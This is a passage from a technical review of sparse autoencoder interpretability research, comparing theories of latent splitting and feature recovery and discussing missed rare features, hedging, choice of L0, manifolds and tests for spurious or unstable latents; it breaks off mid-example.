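Dorrell checked 3,700 frequently active latents in an SAE for GPT-2 Small. No pair violated the condition when the text resembled the training data, but some pairs did on French and German Wikipedia and on code. One latent that tracks French loanwords in English was active across much of the French text, including every time a latent for words like "as" was active. It had therefore become that latent's parent on text the SAE was never optimized for. The absence of violations on training-like text shows that the dictionary suits its objective, but not that its latents match the model's features.

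### How far splitting can go

With no limit on dictionary width, latents can keep splitting until each token has its own. When two latents with different directions are active on a token, a single latent pointing directly at the token can reproduce the same vector with a smaller total activation. Dorrell shows that a dictionary with one latent per token is a global optimum in this limit.

A narrower dictionary can sometimes do equally well, because tokens on the same ray from the SAE's offset can share a latent. When Dorrell trained an SAE with 30 latents on two-dimensional, cross-shaped data, it used only four of them, one for each arm. One feature can also occupy two latents, because a variable that takes a range of values on both sides of the offset lies on two rays and needs a latent for each. This matches the pairs of opposite, frequently active latents that earlier researchers had found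 in SAEs for Gemma 2.

The theory gives an exact test for whether another latent would help. Suppose the SAE's error on one token is a vector of length r. A new latent that points along it with activation a reduces the squared error from r² to (r − a)² and adds 2λa to the penalty. The loss for that token changes by

a² − 2a(r − λ)

The change in loss can be negative only if r is greater than λ. The best activation is then r − λ, which lowers the loss by (r − λ)². If no token has an error longer than λ, a locally optimal dictionary is globally optimal, and widening it does not lower the loss.

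Unlike most rules for choosing width, this one has a definite stopping point. But the analyst sets λ, so the stopping point depends on how much error they are willing to leave. The test also depends on the single worst token. Activations have heavy tails, so a few unusual tokens could justify many more latents than the rest of the data does.

### The case for stable atoms

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, reach a much more optimistic conclusion by assuming more about the model. They assume it represents every input as a weighted sum of at most K directions from a fixed set of M. They call these directions and their activations atoms. M can be far larger than the activation dimension d, but the directions must be different enough that the active atoms can be recovered from the sum.

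Their uniqueness theorem compares the atoms with any other dictionary that reproduces every input exactly:

- No such dictionary can use fewer than K active latents on every input.
- One with fewer than M latents must use at least 2K on some inputs.
- One with exactly M latents and at most K active is the same set of atoms in a different order.

The theorem requires inputs to combine the atoms in sufficiently varied proportions. If "blue" and "square" have the same strengths in every blue square, one combined latent reproduces all of them, and the theorem doesn't apply. If the two strengths vary independently, the blue squares fill part of a plane, and no finite set of directions, used one at a time, can reproduce them all exactly.

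Real SAEs reconstruct activations only approximately and may have far fewer than M latents. Peng and colleagues' second main result, the recovery principle, covers this case. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all atoms beyond the m most common. A dictionary of width m recovers atom i if

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or M. The dictionary must allow K active latents, and its error must be within a constant factor of the lowest possible. The result also assumes that every atom is sometimes active without any given other atom. Widening the dictionary shrinks the tail T(m), so the guarantee extends to rarer atoms while keeping the common ones.

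The guarantee can be weak. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom is proportional to 1/i², the total frequency of the atoms beyond the m-th is roughly proportional to 1/m, and the principle covers about the √(m/C) most common atoms. Even with C = 1, that is only 64 atoms for 4,096 latents and 362 for 131,072. Peng and colleagues report that SAEs recover a much larger share of the atoms in simulations.

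Hierarchies violate the assumption that, for any two atoms, each sometimes occurs without the other, so a separate proof covers families of one parent and two children. It shows that a wide enough dictionary has latents that activate on the same inputs as the parent and each child, though the children's directions may still differ from the true ones. If the theorem's assumptions hold, a parent that splitting removed from a medium-sized dictionary should return in a larger one.

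### Testing the recovery principle

Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for uses such as search. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents and counted two latents as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the SAE with 4,096 latents, 73% of latents for one model and 69% for the other had a match in every larger SAE. When they compared activations instead of directions, the figures were 60% and 66%.

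This is compatible with Leask and colleagues' findings, because a larger dictionary can keep most of a smaller one's directions and still use many of its added latents for new ones. Peng and colleagues counted how many latents in a small SAE survive in larger ones, while Leask and colleagues counted how many in a larger SAE are new.

Latents could also match because the SAEs share a training objective. Comparing SAEs trained on different data is a somewhat harder test. Across five data sets, 26% to 59% of SAE directions had a match in an SAE trained on another data set. PCA directions matched at most 15% of the time, with a median of 1%. SAE directions therefore depend less on the training data than PCA directions do, though two data sets can still produce the same composition if the same features occur together in both.

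To test the hierarchy prediction, Peng and colleagues looked at words grouped by their first letters. The table shows how often the latent that best tracked words starting with "a" activated on four subgroups.

| Width | K | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

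The broad latent has large gaps at 2,048 latents but is nearly complete again at 131,072. In the middle-sized SAE, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" each include part of the "a" direction. In the largest SAE, the directions for different prefixes are almost perpendicular, as expected if each latent tracks only its own prefix.

But K, the number of active latents, also quadrupled between the last two rows. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest ones, the temporary loss disappeared. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from too tight a limit on active latents. I would be more cautious about their claim about width, because the table cannot show that width alone brings back a lost parent feature.

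### What separates the two theories

The main difference is the penalty for activating a latent. Dorrell's penalty applies to every activation, so replacing two active latents with one always lowers it. Peng and colleagues allow up to K active latents without a penalty. If K is large enough for every atom on an input, merging two latents only frees an unneeded slot.

Suppose every text about a pet has a "pet" feature of strength 1 and either a "dog" or a "cat" feature of strength 0.5 or 1.5. The four combinations are equally common, and the three feature directions are perpendicular.

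| Latents | What they represent | Active at once | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pet, mixed with some dog and cat | 1 | 0.71 |
| 2 | Pet with dog, pet with cat | 1 | 0.12 |
| 3 | Pet, dog, cat | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | Each animal at each strength | 1 | 0 |

If at most two latents can be active at once, the error reaches zero with a dictionary of three latents, and a fourth brings no improvement. The parent disappears in the dictionary of two and returns in the dictionary of three, as Peng and colleagues predict. With a penalty on each active latent instead, the dictionary of four is better than the dictionary of three, however small the penalty, so the parent disappears again. The dictionary of four is also better under Dorrell's penalty on the sum of activations.

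The second difference is how varied the data are. Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem needs infinitely many combinations of strengths, but any real sample is finite. A wide enough dictionary can therefore give each token its own latent, and a smaller one can still approximate each token closely with a single latent. If the strengths of "blue" and "square" vary freely, nine evenly spaced directions between them can reproduce any blue square with one active latent and an error below 1% of its squared length. Covering all nine combinations of colour and shape this way takes 81 latents instead of six.

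The theories also cover different widths. The recovery principle applies to dictionaries with fewer latents than the model has atoms, and the uniqueness theorem doesn't cover dictionaries with more than M latents and the same K. Dorrell's limit applies when latents are plentiful. So both theories could be right about the same model, if widening the dictionary recovers more atoms up to some width and causes more splitting beyond it. Nobody knows M for a trained model, so an analyst can't tell whether a given dictionary is above or below that width.

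Dorrell's theory predicts that as an SAE with a penalty on its activations gets wider, its broad latents will keep losing cases to narrower ones. The theory of Peng and colleagues predicts that as an SAE with a generous fixed K gets wider, common latents will stay and most new ones will track rarer features. The evidence so far is consistent with both. Dorrell found no strict parent-child pairs in the GPT-2 SAE, which had a penalty, while Peng and colleagues found 114,762 approximate pairs in their largest TopK SAE. However, the two SAEs also differ in model and width, and the researchers defined pairs differently.

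Loosening the sparsity constraint doesn't always help, though. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes small networks trained on simple logical tasks, which limit the number of meaningful features. With a moderate or strong sparsity penalty, the measured number of features levelled off as the dictionary grew from half to 16 times the size of the hidden layer. With a very weak penalty, it kept growing, and the strongest penalty suppressed the features entirely. A weak penalty probably lets an SAE spread one feature over many latents that activate together, whereas a tight limit favors replacing a broad latent with narrow ones.

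A clearer test would be to widen TopK SAEs on a language model's internal activations at several fixed values of K, tracking the same parent features throughout. Karvonen and colleagues come closest to this, and they found that absorption generally fell as more latents were active. But the SAEs they trained themselves had at most 65,000 latents, and Peng and colleagues saw the best recovery of parents and children only at 65,536 or more. Peng and colleagues suggest testing their theory next on language models' internal activations.

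## Features a dictionary leaves out

A dictionary with millions of latents can still miss features that the model clearly represents. The dictionary may be too small for the number of features, the sparsity level may be wrong, or other features may have taken up the latents.

### Rare features

The best-known measurements of how rarity affects coverage come from Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity*, in which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet.

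| Latents | Dead | Live |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million |

Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them.

The team chose 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. For each concept, they gave Sonnet a prompt naming it and took the five latents that activated most strongly on the last token. Sonnet wrote an explanation of each latent, and a human rater judged whether any explanation specifically picked out the concept. The team then compared the results with how often each name appeared in text similar to the SAEs' training data.

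Common concepts almost always had their own latent, and rare ones usually didn't. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live latents. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents to have an even chance.

Templeton and colleagues suggest a link with Zipf's law, under which the n-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/n. If that frequency is c/n, with c slightly below 1, and a dictionary with m live latents learns the most common concepts first, then the rarest concept it learns has a frequency of c/m. Their results follow this pattern.

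### A concept seen once in ten million tokens

For a concept that appears once in ten million tokens, the rule gives even odds that a dictionary with slightly under 10 million live latents includes it. This is between the live counts of the two larger dictionaries, so the estimate is an interpolation. The total width needed depends on what share of latents survive. If about 35% survive, as in Anthropic's largest SAE, the dictionary needs about 28 million latents. If 93% survive, as in the largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4, it needs about 11 million.

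This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of several:

- It gives only even odds. The chance of finding a latent rises gradually with frequency, so a reliable search would need a wider dictionary.
- The live count is itself uncertain. A perfect latent for this concept would have a 37% chance of staying silent for 10 million tokens and so being counted as dead.
- The team measured frequency by searching for the name between two spaces. This misses descriptions that don't use the name and includes other meanings, as with the element lead.
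- The rule comes from three dictionaries on one layer of one model, all with the same sparsity penalty.

The amount of training data matters too. A billion tokens would contain the concept only about 100 times, and nobody knows how many examples an SAE needs to learn it.

A concept without its own latent may still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City. But someone searching for a single New York City latent would not find one.

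### Missing features at the correct width

Rare features can go missing even when there are enough latents for all of them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at once. The features' frequencies ranged from about 6% down to 0.0003%, evenly spread on a logarithmic scale. They tested four types of SAE, each with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20.

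All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. Anthropic's rule would put the threshold here at about 1 in 3,200, and 54% of the features are more common than that. The TopK result is therefore not far from what the rule predicts, while the other three fall far short.

When Korznikov and colleagues made all features equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, so the data contained enough information to find the directions, at least in that easier case. The other three SAEs still recovered almost none, so rarity was not their only problem. The setting also has unusually many features, 32 per dimension.

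A similar failure appears with real images. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), the latent that best matched "purple underparts" in a collection of bird photographs retrieved four images, none of which showed a bird with purple underparts. The paper attributes this to the small number of such birds in the data. Larger dictionaries also didn't always match the labelled concepts better. For one type of SAE, the match score minus that of an untrained SAE of the same size was highest at 512 latents and declined in larger dictionaries.

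### Hedging

A feature without its own latent can also distort the latents of other features. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows this with a single-latent SAE and data with two features. The features have perpendicular directions and strength 1, and the first is active on 25% of inputs. The result depends on how often the second feature occurs with and without the first.

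| Relation | Second feature present when first is on | Second feature present when first is off | What the latent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | The first feature only |
| Parent and child | 20% | 0% | The first plus some of the second |
| Positive correlation | 20% | 10% | The same mixture, unless the sparsity penalty is strong |
| Negative correlation | 10% | 20% | The first minus some of the second |

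The mixing happens because it lowers the reconstruction error. In the parent-and-child case, 20% of inputs contain only the first feature and 5% contain both. Suppose the latent points at an angle φ from the first feature towards the second, and its activation is the projection of the input onto that direction. With no offset, the average squared error is

0.20 sin²φ + 0.05 (1 − sin 2φ)

A latent that tracks only the first feature has φ = 0 and an error of 0.050. The error is lowest, at 0.038, when tan 2φ = 0.5, or φ is about 13 degrees. The latent then contains 24% as much of the second feature as of the first, close to the quarter that Chanin and colleagues found in their trained SAE.

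A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't prevent this mixing when the second feature occurs only with the first, because the mixed latent then activates no more often than a correct one. If the features are only positively correlated, the mixed latent also activates when the second feature occurs alone, so a strong enough penalty can make the correct latent the better solution.

When the SAE had two latents instead of one, it learned both correlated features correctly. But when the two features are a parent and child, adding a second latent replaces hedging with absorption. Making a dictionary narrower to reduce absorption therefore risks more hedging.

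### Measuring hedging in language models

Nobody knows the correct directions to compare latents with in a language model, so Chanin and colleagues add 64 new latents to a trained SAE and continue training. If an old latent had mixed in part of a feature that now gets its own latent, the old latent should lose that part. They measure how much the old latents' directions change along the new ones, and compare this with the change in a copy of the SAE that trained for just as long without additions. They then subtract the change expected along 64 random directions.

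On a middle layer of Gemma-2-2b, this measure was much higher in SAEs with 4,096 or fewer latents than in wider ones. It fell as the dictionary grew but was still above zero at 65,536 latents, the largest width tested. In one example, the team added one latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents, and the new latent came to track stylesheet files in web pages. The old latent that changed most along the new direction tracked "rel", an HTML attribute used to link to such files.

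The trend with width is good evidence of hedging, but the amount still measured in wide SAEs is harder to interpret. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so an old latent's ordinary drift could align better with learned directions than with random ones. Some of the measured hedging could therefore be ordinary drift.

Hedging is also a drawback of Matryoshka SAEs, whose narrow inner dictionaries make it worse. Chanin and colleagues gave the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss to balance hedging against feature absorption. On Gemma-2-2b, giving each dictionary about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one improved several benchmark scores over both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs. Higher weights did better on one test of removing unwanted associations, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

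*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested narrow dictionaries on a larger artificial problem. The data combined 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with correlations and hierarchies among the features. The SAEs had 4,096 latents, so at least three-quarters of the features had no latent of their own. F1 scores measured how well each latent detected its best-matching feature, combining the share of the latent's firings that were correct with the share of the feature's occurrences it detected. The best SAE design reached about 0.88. Classifiers trained with labels for the 4,096 most frequent features averaged 0.97, so those features were easy to read from the activations even though the SAEs represented them imperfectly.

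### When L0 is wrong

A dictionary can be wide enough and still mix features if too few latents can be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) generated data from five features, with an average of two active per input. One feature was positively correlated with each of the other four. An SAE with five latents and an L0 of 2 learned all five features. When they started another SAE at that solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four features each took on part of the feature correlated with all of them.

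The next experiment used 50 features, with an average of 11 active. At an L0 of 5, every latent was wrong. At 18, some latents mixed features but many were correct. The SAE trained at an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, while one with the correct directions, restricted to the same L0, had 4.88. Comparing the two by reconstruction error would therefore favour the wrong dictionary.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a way to look for a suitable L0 without knowing the true features:

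1. Train SAEs of the same width with different values of L0.
2. Take a batch of b tokens, subtract the SAE's offset from each activation, and project the result onto every latent's decoder direction.
3. Sort all the projections from largest to smallest, and record the one at position n × b. The analyst sets n well above any plausible L0, up to about half the width.
4. Choose the L0 that gives the lowest recorded value.

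Most latents should be irrelevant to any given token, so the token's activation should have a projection near zero on their directions. If a latent mixes several features, the projection on its direction will be larger whenever any of those features is present. In the 50-feature test, the recorded value was lowest at the true L0 of 11 for both values of n tested.

They also tested SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. The signal rose sharply when L0 fell much below 200. Across more than 100 tasks, classifiers that used only a few latents also worked best at an L0 of about 200. This agreement is encouraging, but the signal was less clear than in the artificial data. On one Gemma layer, the curve was nearly flat over a long range, and they relied on the elbow just before the sharp rise. A single L0 may not suit every latent. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to mix fewer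 features than at 200, while others mixed more.

They conclude that most SAEs in use have too low an L0. The releases by McDougall and colleagues and by the Qwen team do all have an L0 of 150 or less, but they cover different models and widths, so 200 isn't necessarily right for them.

### Why width and L0 belong together

The right L0 depends on which features the dictionary can represent. Suppose a model has 100 common features, each active on 5% of tokens, and 10,000 rare ones, each active on 0.05%. On average, five common features and five rare ones are then active on each token.

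| Width | Features with a latent | Suitable L0 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | The common ones | 5 |
| 10,100 | All of them | 10 |

Widening the dictionary to 10,100 latents while keeping L0 at 5 gives the SAE enough latents for every feature but only half the activations it needs. The SAE can then lower its error by mixing features that occur together. Raising L0 to 10 in the narrow dictionary instead leaves five spare activations per token, which the latents can use for features they don't properly track.

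Chanin and Garriga-Alonso kept the width fixed in their language-model tests, so they didn't measure how the best L0 changes with width. In the hedging measurements, L0 ranged from about 5 to 200 at a width of 8,192 and affected hedging much less than width did. L0 may still be important, because the measure detects only mixing that goes away when new latents are added. If too few latents can be active at once, adding latents to the dictionary may not reduce the mixing.

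*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) varied dictionary width and L0 on image and text embeddings. At a fixed width, singling out a concept usually required combining more latents when L0 was higher, with average rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.82. For one type of SAE, this behaviour changed at an L0 that depended on width. The paper therefore suggests reporting the share of latents that are active, L0/m, as well as L0. In the example above, though, the suitable share falls from 5% to 0.1% as the dictionary grows, so a constant share would not work either.

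### Latents spent on manifolds

So far each feature has needed only one latent. A feature manifold is a feature with more than one dimension, such as the day of the week, which a model may represent as a point on a circle. Two perpendicular directions can describe a circle, but an SAE needs four latents to cover it because activations can't be negative. The SAE can lower its loss further by giving each short stretch of the circle its own latent. Michaud and colleagues found that a circle could take up dozens of latents before the loss stopped falling.

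Michaud and colleagues treat training as a problem of dividing m latents among features. If feature i is active with probability pᵢ and receives nᵢ latents, the total loss is

Σ pᵢ L(nᵢ), with Σ nᵢ = m

For a feature that is simply on or off, L drops only once, but for a manifold they assume that it keeps falling in proportion to n^(−β). As in their simpler model, the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^(−(1+α)). When every feature is a manifold, the best division has two regimes:

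| Condition | Number of features found | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| α < β | Proportional to m | Proportional to m^(−α) |
| β < α | Proportional to m^((1+β)/(1+α)) | Proportional to m^(−β) |

In the second, pathological regime, adding latents to a common manifold reduces the loss more than giving a rare feature its first latent. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times wider finds only about five times as many features. A single manifold can cause this. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold and α was 0.5, an SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million features.

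Whether this happens in practice depends on the shape of real manifolds. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points at a fixed distance from the centre of a sphere, the loss could keep falling beyond 10,000 latents, with β around 0.05 for spheres of six to eight dimensions. When the distance varied, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension. They consider varying distance more realistic, so the second result is their strongest evidence against the pathological regime.

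Their estimate of α is less convincing. They sorted the latents of two Gemma SAEs by frequency and found slopes of −0.74 and −0.57 on log-log axes. They take these to imply an α between about 0.5 and 0.7, but in their model the slope is −(1 + α), so these values would make α negative. Frequencies that fall so slowly favour finding new features over subdividing common ones. However, the slopes cover only part of the range, and splitting and absorption can change how often latents activate.

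Michaud and colleagues also checked whether latents crowd together, as they should if many share one manifold. In SAEs for one Gemma layer, only about 10 to 100 latents had a neighbour pointing in almost the same direction. In the SAE they examined more closely, all of those neighbours were dead. They found more crowding in an image model, but duplicate latents could explain it. They leave open whether real SAEs are in the pathological regime.

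In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence that real SAEs use extra latents to represent manifolds. They studied concepts such as colours, temperatures and years in Llama-3.1-8B, using five types of SAE. For each manifold, they added latents one at a time and measured how much of its variation the chosen latents explained. The explained share kept rising well after the number of latents exceeded the manifold's number of dimensions. On the manifold for years, most SAEs had some latents that tracked the last digit, activating every ten years, and others that tracked the decade.

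These results show that manifolds take up more latents than necessary, but not that they take up more and more as the dictionary grows. Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs at only two widths, 8 and 16 times the activation dimension, and their main results average over both.

The paper also proposes recovering manifolds from an existing dictionary by grouping latents that tend to activate together or to exclude one another. On one SAE, this recovered known manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias, and found another that seems to track uncertainty in scientific measurements. A concept with no single latent may therefore still be visible in a group of latents. The paper warns that the grouping is unreliable when latents respond to several things at once.

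### The unexplained residual

Interpretability researchers sometimes call the part of a model that SAEs don't explain "dark matter". One measure of it is the residual, the difference between the activations and their reconstruction. Anthropic's three SAEs each explained at least 65% of the variance, so the residual accounted for at most 35% of it.

Leaving out one rare feature barely changes the residual, but leaving out many could change it substantially. Suppose each is active on one token in ten million and accounts for a tenth of the variance on that token. With thirty-five million such features, an average of 3.5 would be active per token, which would account for a residual of 35%.

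Rare features are only one possible explanation for an SAE's reconstruction error. Michaud and colleagues also point to structure that doesn't fit the SAE's assumptions, and Gao and colleagues suggest unstructured noise. A wider dictionary might capture rare features, but it would do little about noise, and structure that doesn't fit the assumptions may need a different method.

### Training on a narrower domain

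If a dictionary misses a feature because it is rare, an analyst can make the feature more common in the training text instead of widening the dictionary. Suppose a concept appears once in 10 million tokens overall, but only in physics texts, which make up 0.1% of the data. Within those texts, it appears once in 10,000 tokens. If Anthropic's rule holds there, a dictionary trained only on physics would need about 10,000 live latents, instead of 10 million, for a 50% chance of finding it.

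In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) specialized an SAE for physics text, using Gemma-2b. They used about 9,200 tokens of physics papers to find 13.9 million related tokens in a large collection of web text, then continued training a general SAE with 16,384 latents on the related text. At the same L0, the specialized SAE preserved the language model's predictions on physics text better than an SAE that continued training on the whole web collection. Searching by meaning gave better training text than searching by keyword, especially when they tested the SAE on a different style of physics text.

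To measure coverage, Muhamed and colleagues listed the ten output tokens that each latent promotes most and checked how many of the tokens in physics papers appeared on at least one list. The specialized SAE covered a much larger share of the rare tokens, many of which were physics terms. This evidence is indirect because a latent can promote a word without tracking the corresponding concept.

They also tried a loss that gives more weight to badly reconstructed examples. For N examples with losses L₁ to L_N, it is

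(1/t) · log[(e^(tL₁) + … + e^(tL_N)) / N]

Tilted empirical risk minimization combines the losses on individual examples using a parameter t. When t is close to zero, the result is close to the ordinary average, and as t grows, it approaches the largest loss. For two examples with losses of 1 and 3, the average is 2, but t = 5 gives 2.86. Training with this objective produced latents that covered more rare concepts but were less precise.

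Muhamed and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so that it could rely on gender. They then removed the latents that contributed most to this reliance. Using specialized SAEs raised accuracy on the worst-performing group by 12.5%. But they chose which latents to remove, and how many, using labelled data in which gender and profession were balanced. An analyst who doesn't already suspect a particular shortcut would not have such data.

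Specialized training can also make an SAE more likely to learn combined latents, because features that rarely occur together in general text may often do so in a narrow domain. An SAE trained on French contracts, for example, might learn a single latent for "French legal text". Because the analyst has to choose the domain first, this approach is most useful for finding rare features of a kind they already expect.

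## Telling spurious latents from real ones

A latent can have a clear label, such as "French legal text", and still match no feature in the model. Researchers look for such latents by running their tests on untrained networks or SAEs, retraining the SAE from a different random seed, and using statistical methods that limit false discoveries.

### SAEs trained on random networks

Most SAEs have too many latents to label by hand. In automated interpretability, a language model reads passages that activate a latent and writes an explanation, and a test then measures how well the explanation predicts where the latent activates. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to networks with random weights.

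The study used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained TopK SAEs with 64 times as many latents as activation dimensions. Some SAEs were trained on activations from the trained models, and others on activations from the same models before training or from copies whose trained weights were replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. As a control, a trained model was given a new random vector for every token, so the same word had a different vector each time it appeared.

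The SAEs for random networks got interpretability scores close to those for trained networks, especially in the larger models. Only the control scored near chance. The SAEs for random and trained networks also often explained a similar share of variance. Changing the dictionary size from 16 to 128 times the activation dimension in Pythia-160M did not alter the pattern.

Random networks score well because they still carry information about their input. Suppose a token's vector is zD, where z is a sparse code and D a dictionary. A layer that multiplies it by a random matrix R produces z(DR), which has the same sparse code but a different dictionary. Real layers are not linear, but random nonlinear networks seemed to preserve sparse structure, and sometimes increase it, in small experiments by Heap and colleagues.

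One latent in the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model activates on the word "trainers". The untrained network does represent which word it received, so the latent isn't strictly spurious. But because an untrained model can have such a latent, a high interpretability score is not evidence that a model learned anything.

Heap and colleagues found a better signal in the entropy of each latent's activation across tokens, which measures how widely the activation is spread. A latent that activates only on "trainers" has an entropy of zero, while one that activates equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models, as expected if those layers represent more abstract features, but stayed low in random networks. Some latents in the trained model had both high entropy and a high interpretability score, which was rare in the random networks.

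This suggests a test for individual latents, modeled on parallel analysis, that keeps only those scoring above the 95th percentile for random networks. The test would be useless with interpretability scores alone, because if trained and random networks had the same distribution of scores, only 5% of the trained model's latents would pass, however many were real. A score that combined interpretability with entropy could do better, though it would reject real features that concern a single word.

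### Why wider dictionaries match more labels by chance

Comparing against a random network tests whether training the model mattered, and comparing against an untrained SAE on a trained model tests whether training the SAE mattered. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* uses the second comparison for SAEs on image models. For each concept that people labelled in the images, it finds the latent, or small group of latents, whose activations best match the labels. The SAE's score is the average quality of these matches.

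An untrained SAE's score rose steadily as its width grew from 128 to 4,096 latents, on both image collections and both models tested, because each concept is matched with the best latent in the whole dictionary. If a random latent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching a concept well, the chance that the dictionary contains such a latent is 12% with 128 latents and 98% with 4,096.

Comparing raw scores favours wider dictionaries even if training added nothing. Suppose a trained SAE scores 0.30 at a small width and 0.34 at a larger one, while untrained SAEs of those sizes score 0.15 and 0.22. The wider SAE has the higher raw score, but training improved the narrower one by 0.15 and the wider one by only 0.12. The study therefore subtracts the untrained score at each width.

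Subtraction corrects the average but doesn't identify which matches arose by chance. It also leaves in matches where the correlation is real but the latent responds to something other than the matched concept. In one example, the four images that most activated the latent for "sports ball" all showed tennis scenes, and one had no visible ball.

To catch such cases, the study used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as the same bird with a plain breast and with a spotted one. A latent that tracks spotted breasts should turn on when the spots appear. Untrained SAEs scored almost zero on this test. For TopK SAEs trained on bird photographs with the image model CLIP, the corrected match score kept rising up to 2,048 latents, but the score on edited pairs peaked at a much smaller width and then fell sharply. A wider dictionary can therefore match labels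 better while its latents respond less reliably to the attributes those labels describe.

### Training again from a different start

An SAE's initial weights are random, set by a number called the seed. If its latents match features in the model, an SAE trained from a different seed should learn many of the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, using TopK SAEs trained on the same data in the same order.

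One way to find the latents that two SAEs share is to pair each latent in one with a different latent in the other, choosing the pairs that give the highest average cosine similarity. This is done once for encoder directions and once for decoder directions. A latent counts as shared if both pairings give it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Unrelated directions in hundreds of dimensions almost never have a similarity that high by chance.

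Two SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their latents, and SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. The two comparisons differ in model as well as width, but overlap also fell with width when Paulo and Belrose varied only the width on Pythia. Overlap rose with longer training.

They then trained more Pythia SAEs, for a total of nine. On average, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same independent 58% chance of going unmatched in each comparison, only about 1% would go unmatched in all eight. Some latents must therefore be much more reproducible than others.

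Many latents without a match were easy to interpret. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation predicted its activations well. The closest latent in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and activated on something unrelated. Depending on which SAE they trained, an analyst with only one of the two would have had either no reason to doubt the latent or no idea that it could exist.

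### Stable and unstable latents

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured reproducibility latent by latent. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on a middle layer of GPT-2, changing only the initial weights. For each latent in one SAE, they calculated

reappearance probability = (other SAEs with a latent at cosine similarity 0.7 or more) / 95

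A latent counts as stable if it has a match in at least 95% of the other SAEs (91 or more), and unstable if it has a match in at most 5% (4 or fewer). About half of the latents were stable and 8–10% unstable. Training on ten times more data left about 8% unstable.

Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To allow for this, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the unstable latents still barely reduced the variance explained and only slightly worsened GPT-2's predictions, while removing the stable ones harmed both much more.

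Stable and unstable latents also tracked different things. Among latents with good explanations, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of explanations for unstable latents and 11% for stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% of explanations for unstable latents and 32% for stable ones. A typical unstable latent tracked words starting with "Tro", while a typical stable one tracked "so as to" and similar phrases.

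Stability also distinguished trained networks from random ones much better than interpretability scores did. The share of stable latents fell sharply in SAEs trained on a randomly initialized GPT-2, although many latents still had convincing explanations.

The effect of width was less consistent than in Paulo and Belrose's tests:

| Model and layer | Unstable, 16,384 latents | Unstable, 65,536 latents | Stable, 16,384 latents | Stable, 65,536 latents |
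|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 22% | 9% | 34% | 39% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 3% | 4% | 48% | 43% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 6% | 47% | 51% | 32% |
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 18 | 0.5% | 2% | 68% | 51% |

The number of stable latents rose even where their share fell, going from about 11,000 to 33,000 in the Gemma layer. A wider dictionary can therefore contain both more reproducible latents and more latents that an analyst shouldn't trust individually.

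### Spurious, or one basis among many?

An unstable latent need not be noise. Suppose a model uses a three-dimensional space, and one SAE describes it with latents along the three axes. Another SAE uses these directions:

(2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3

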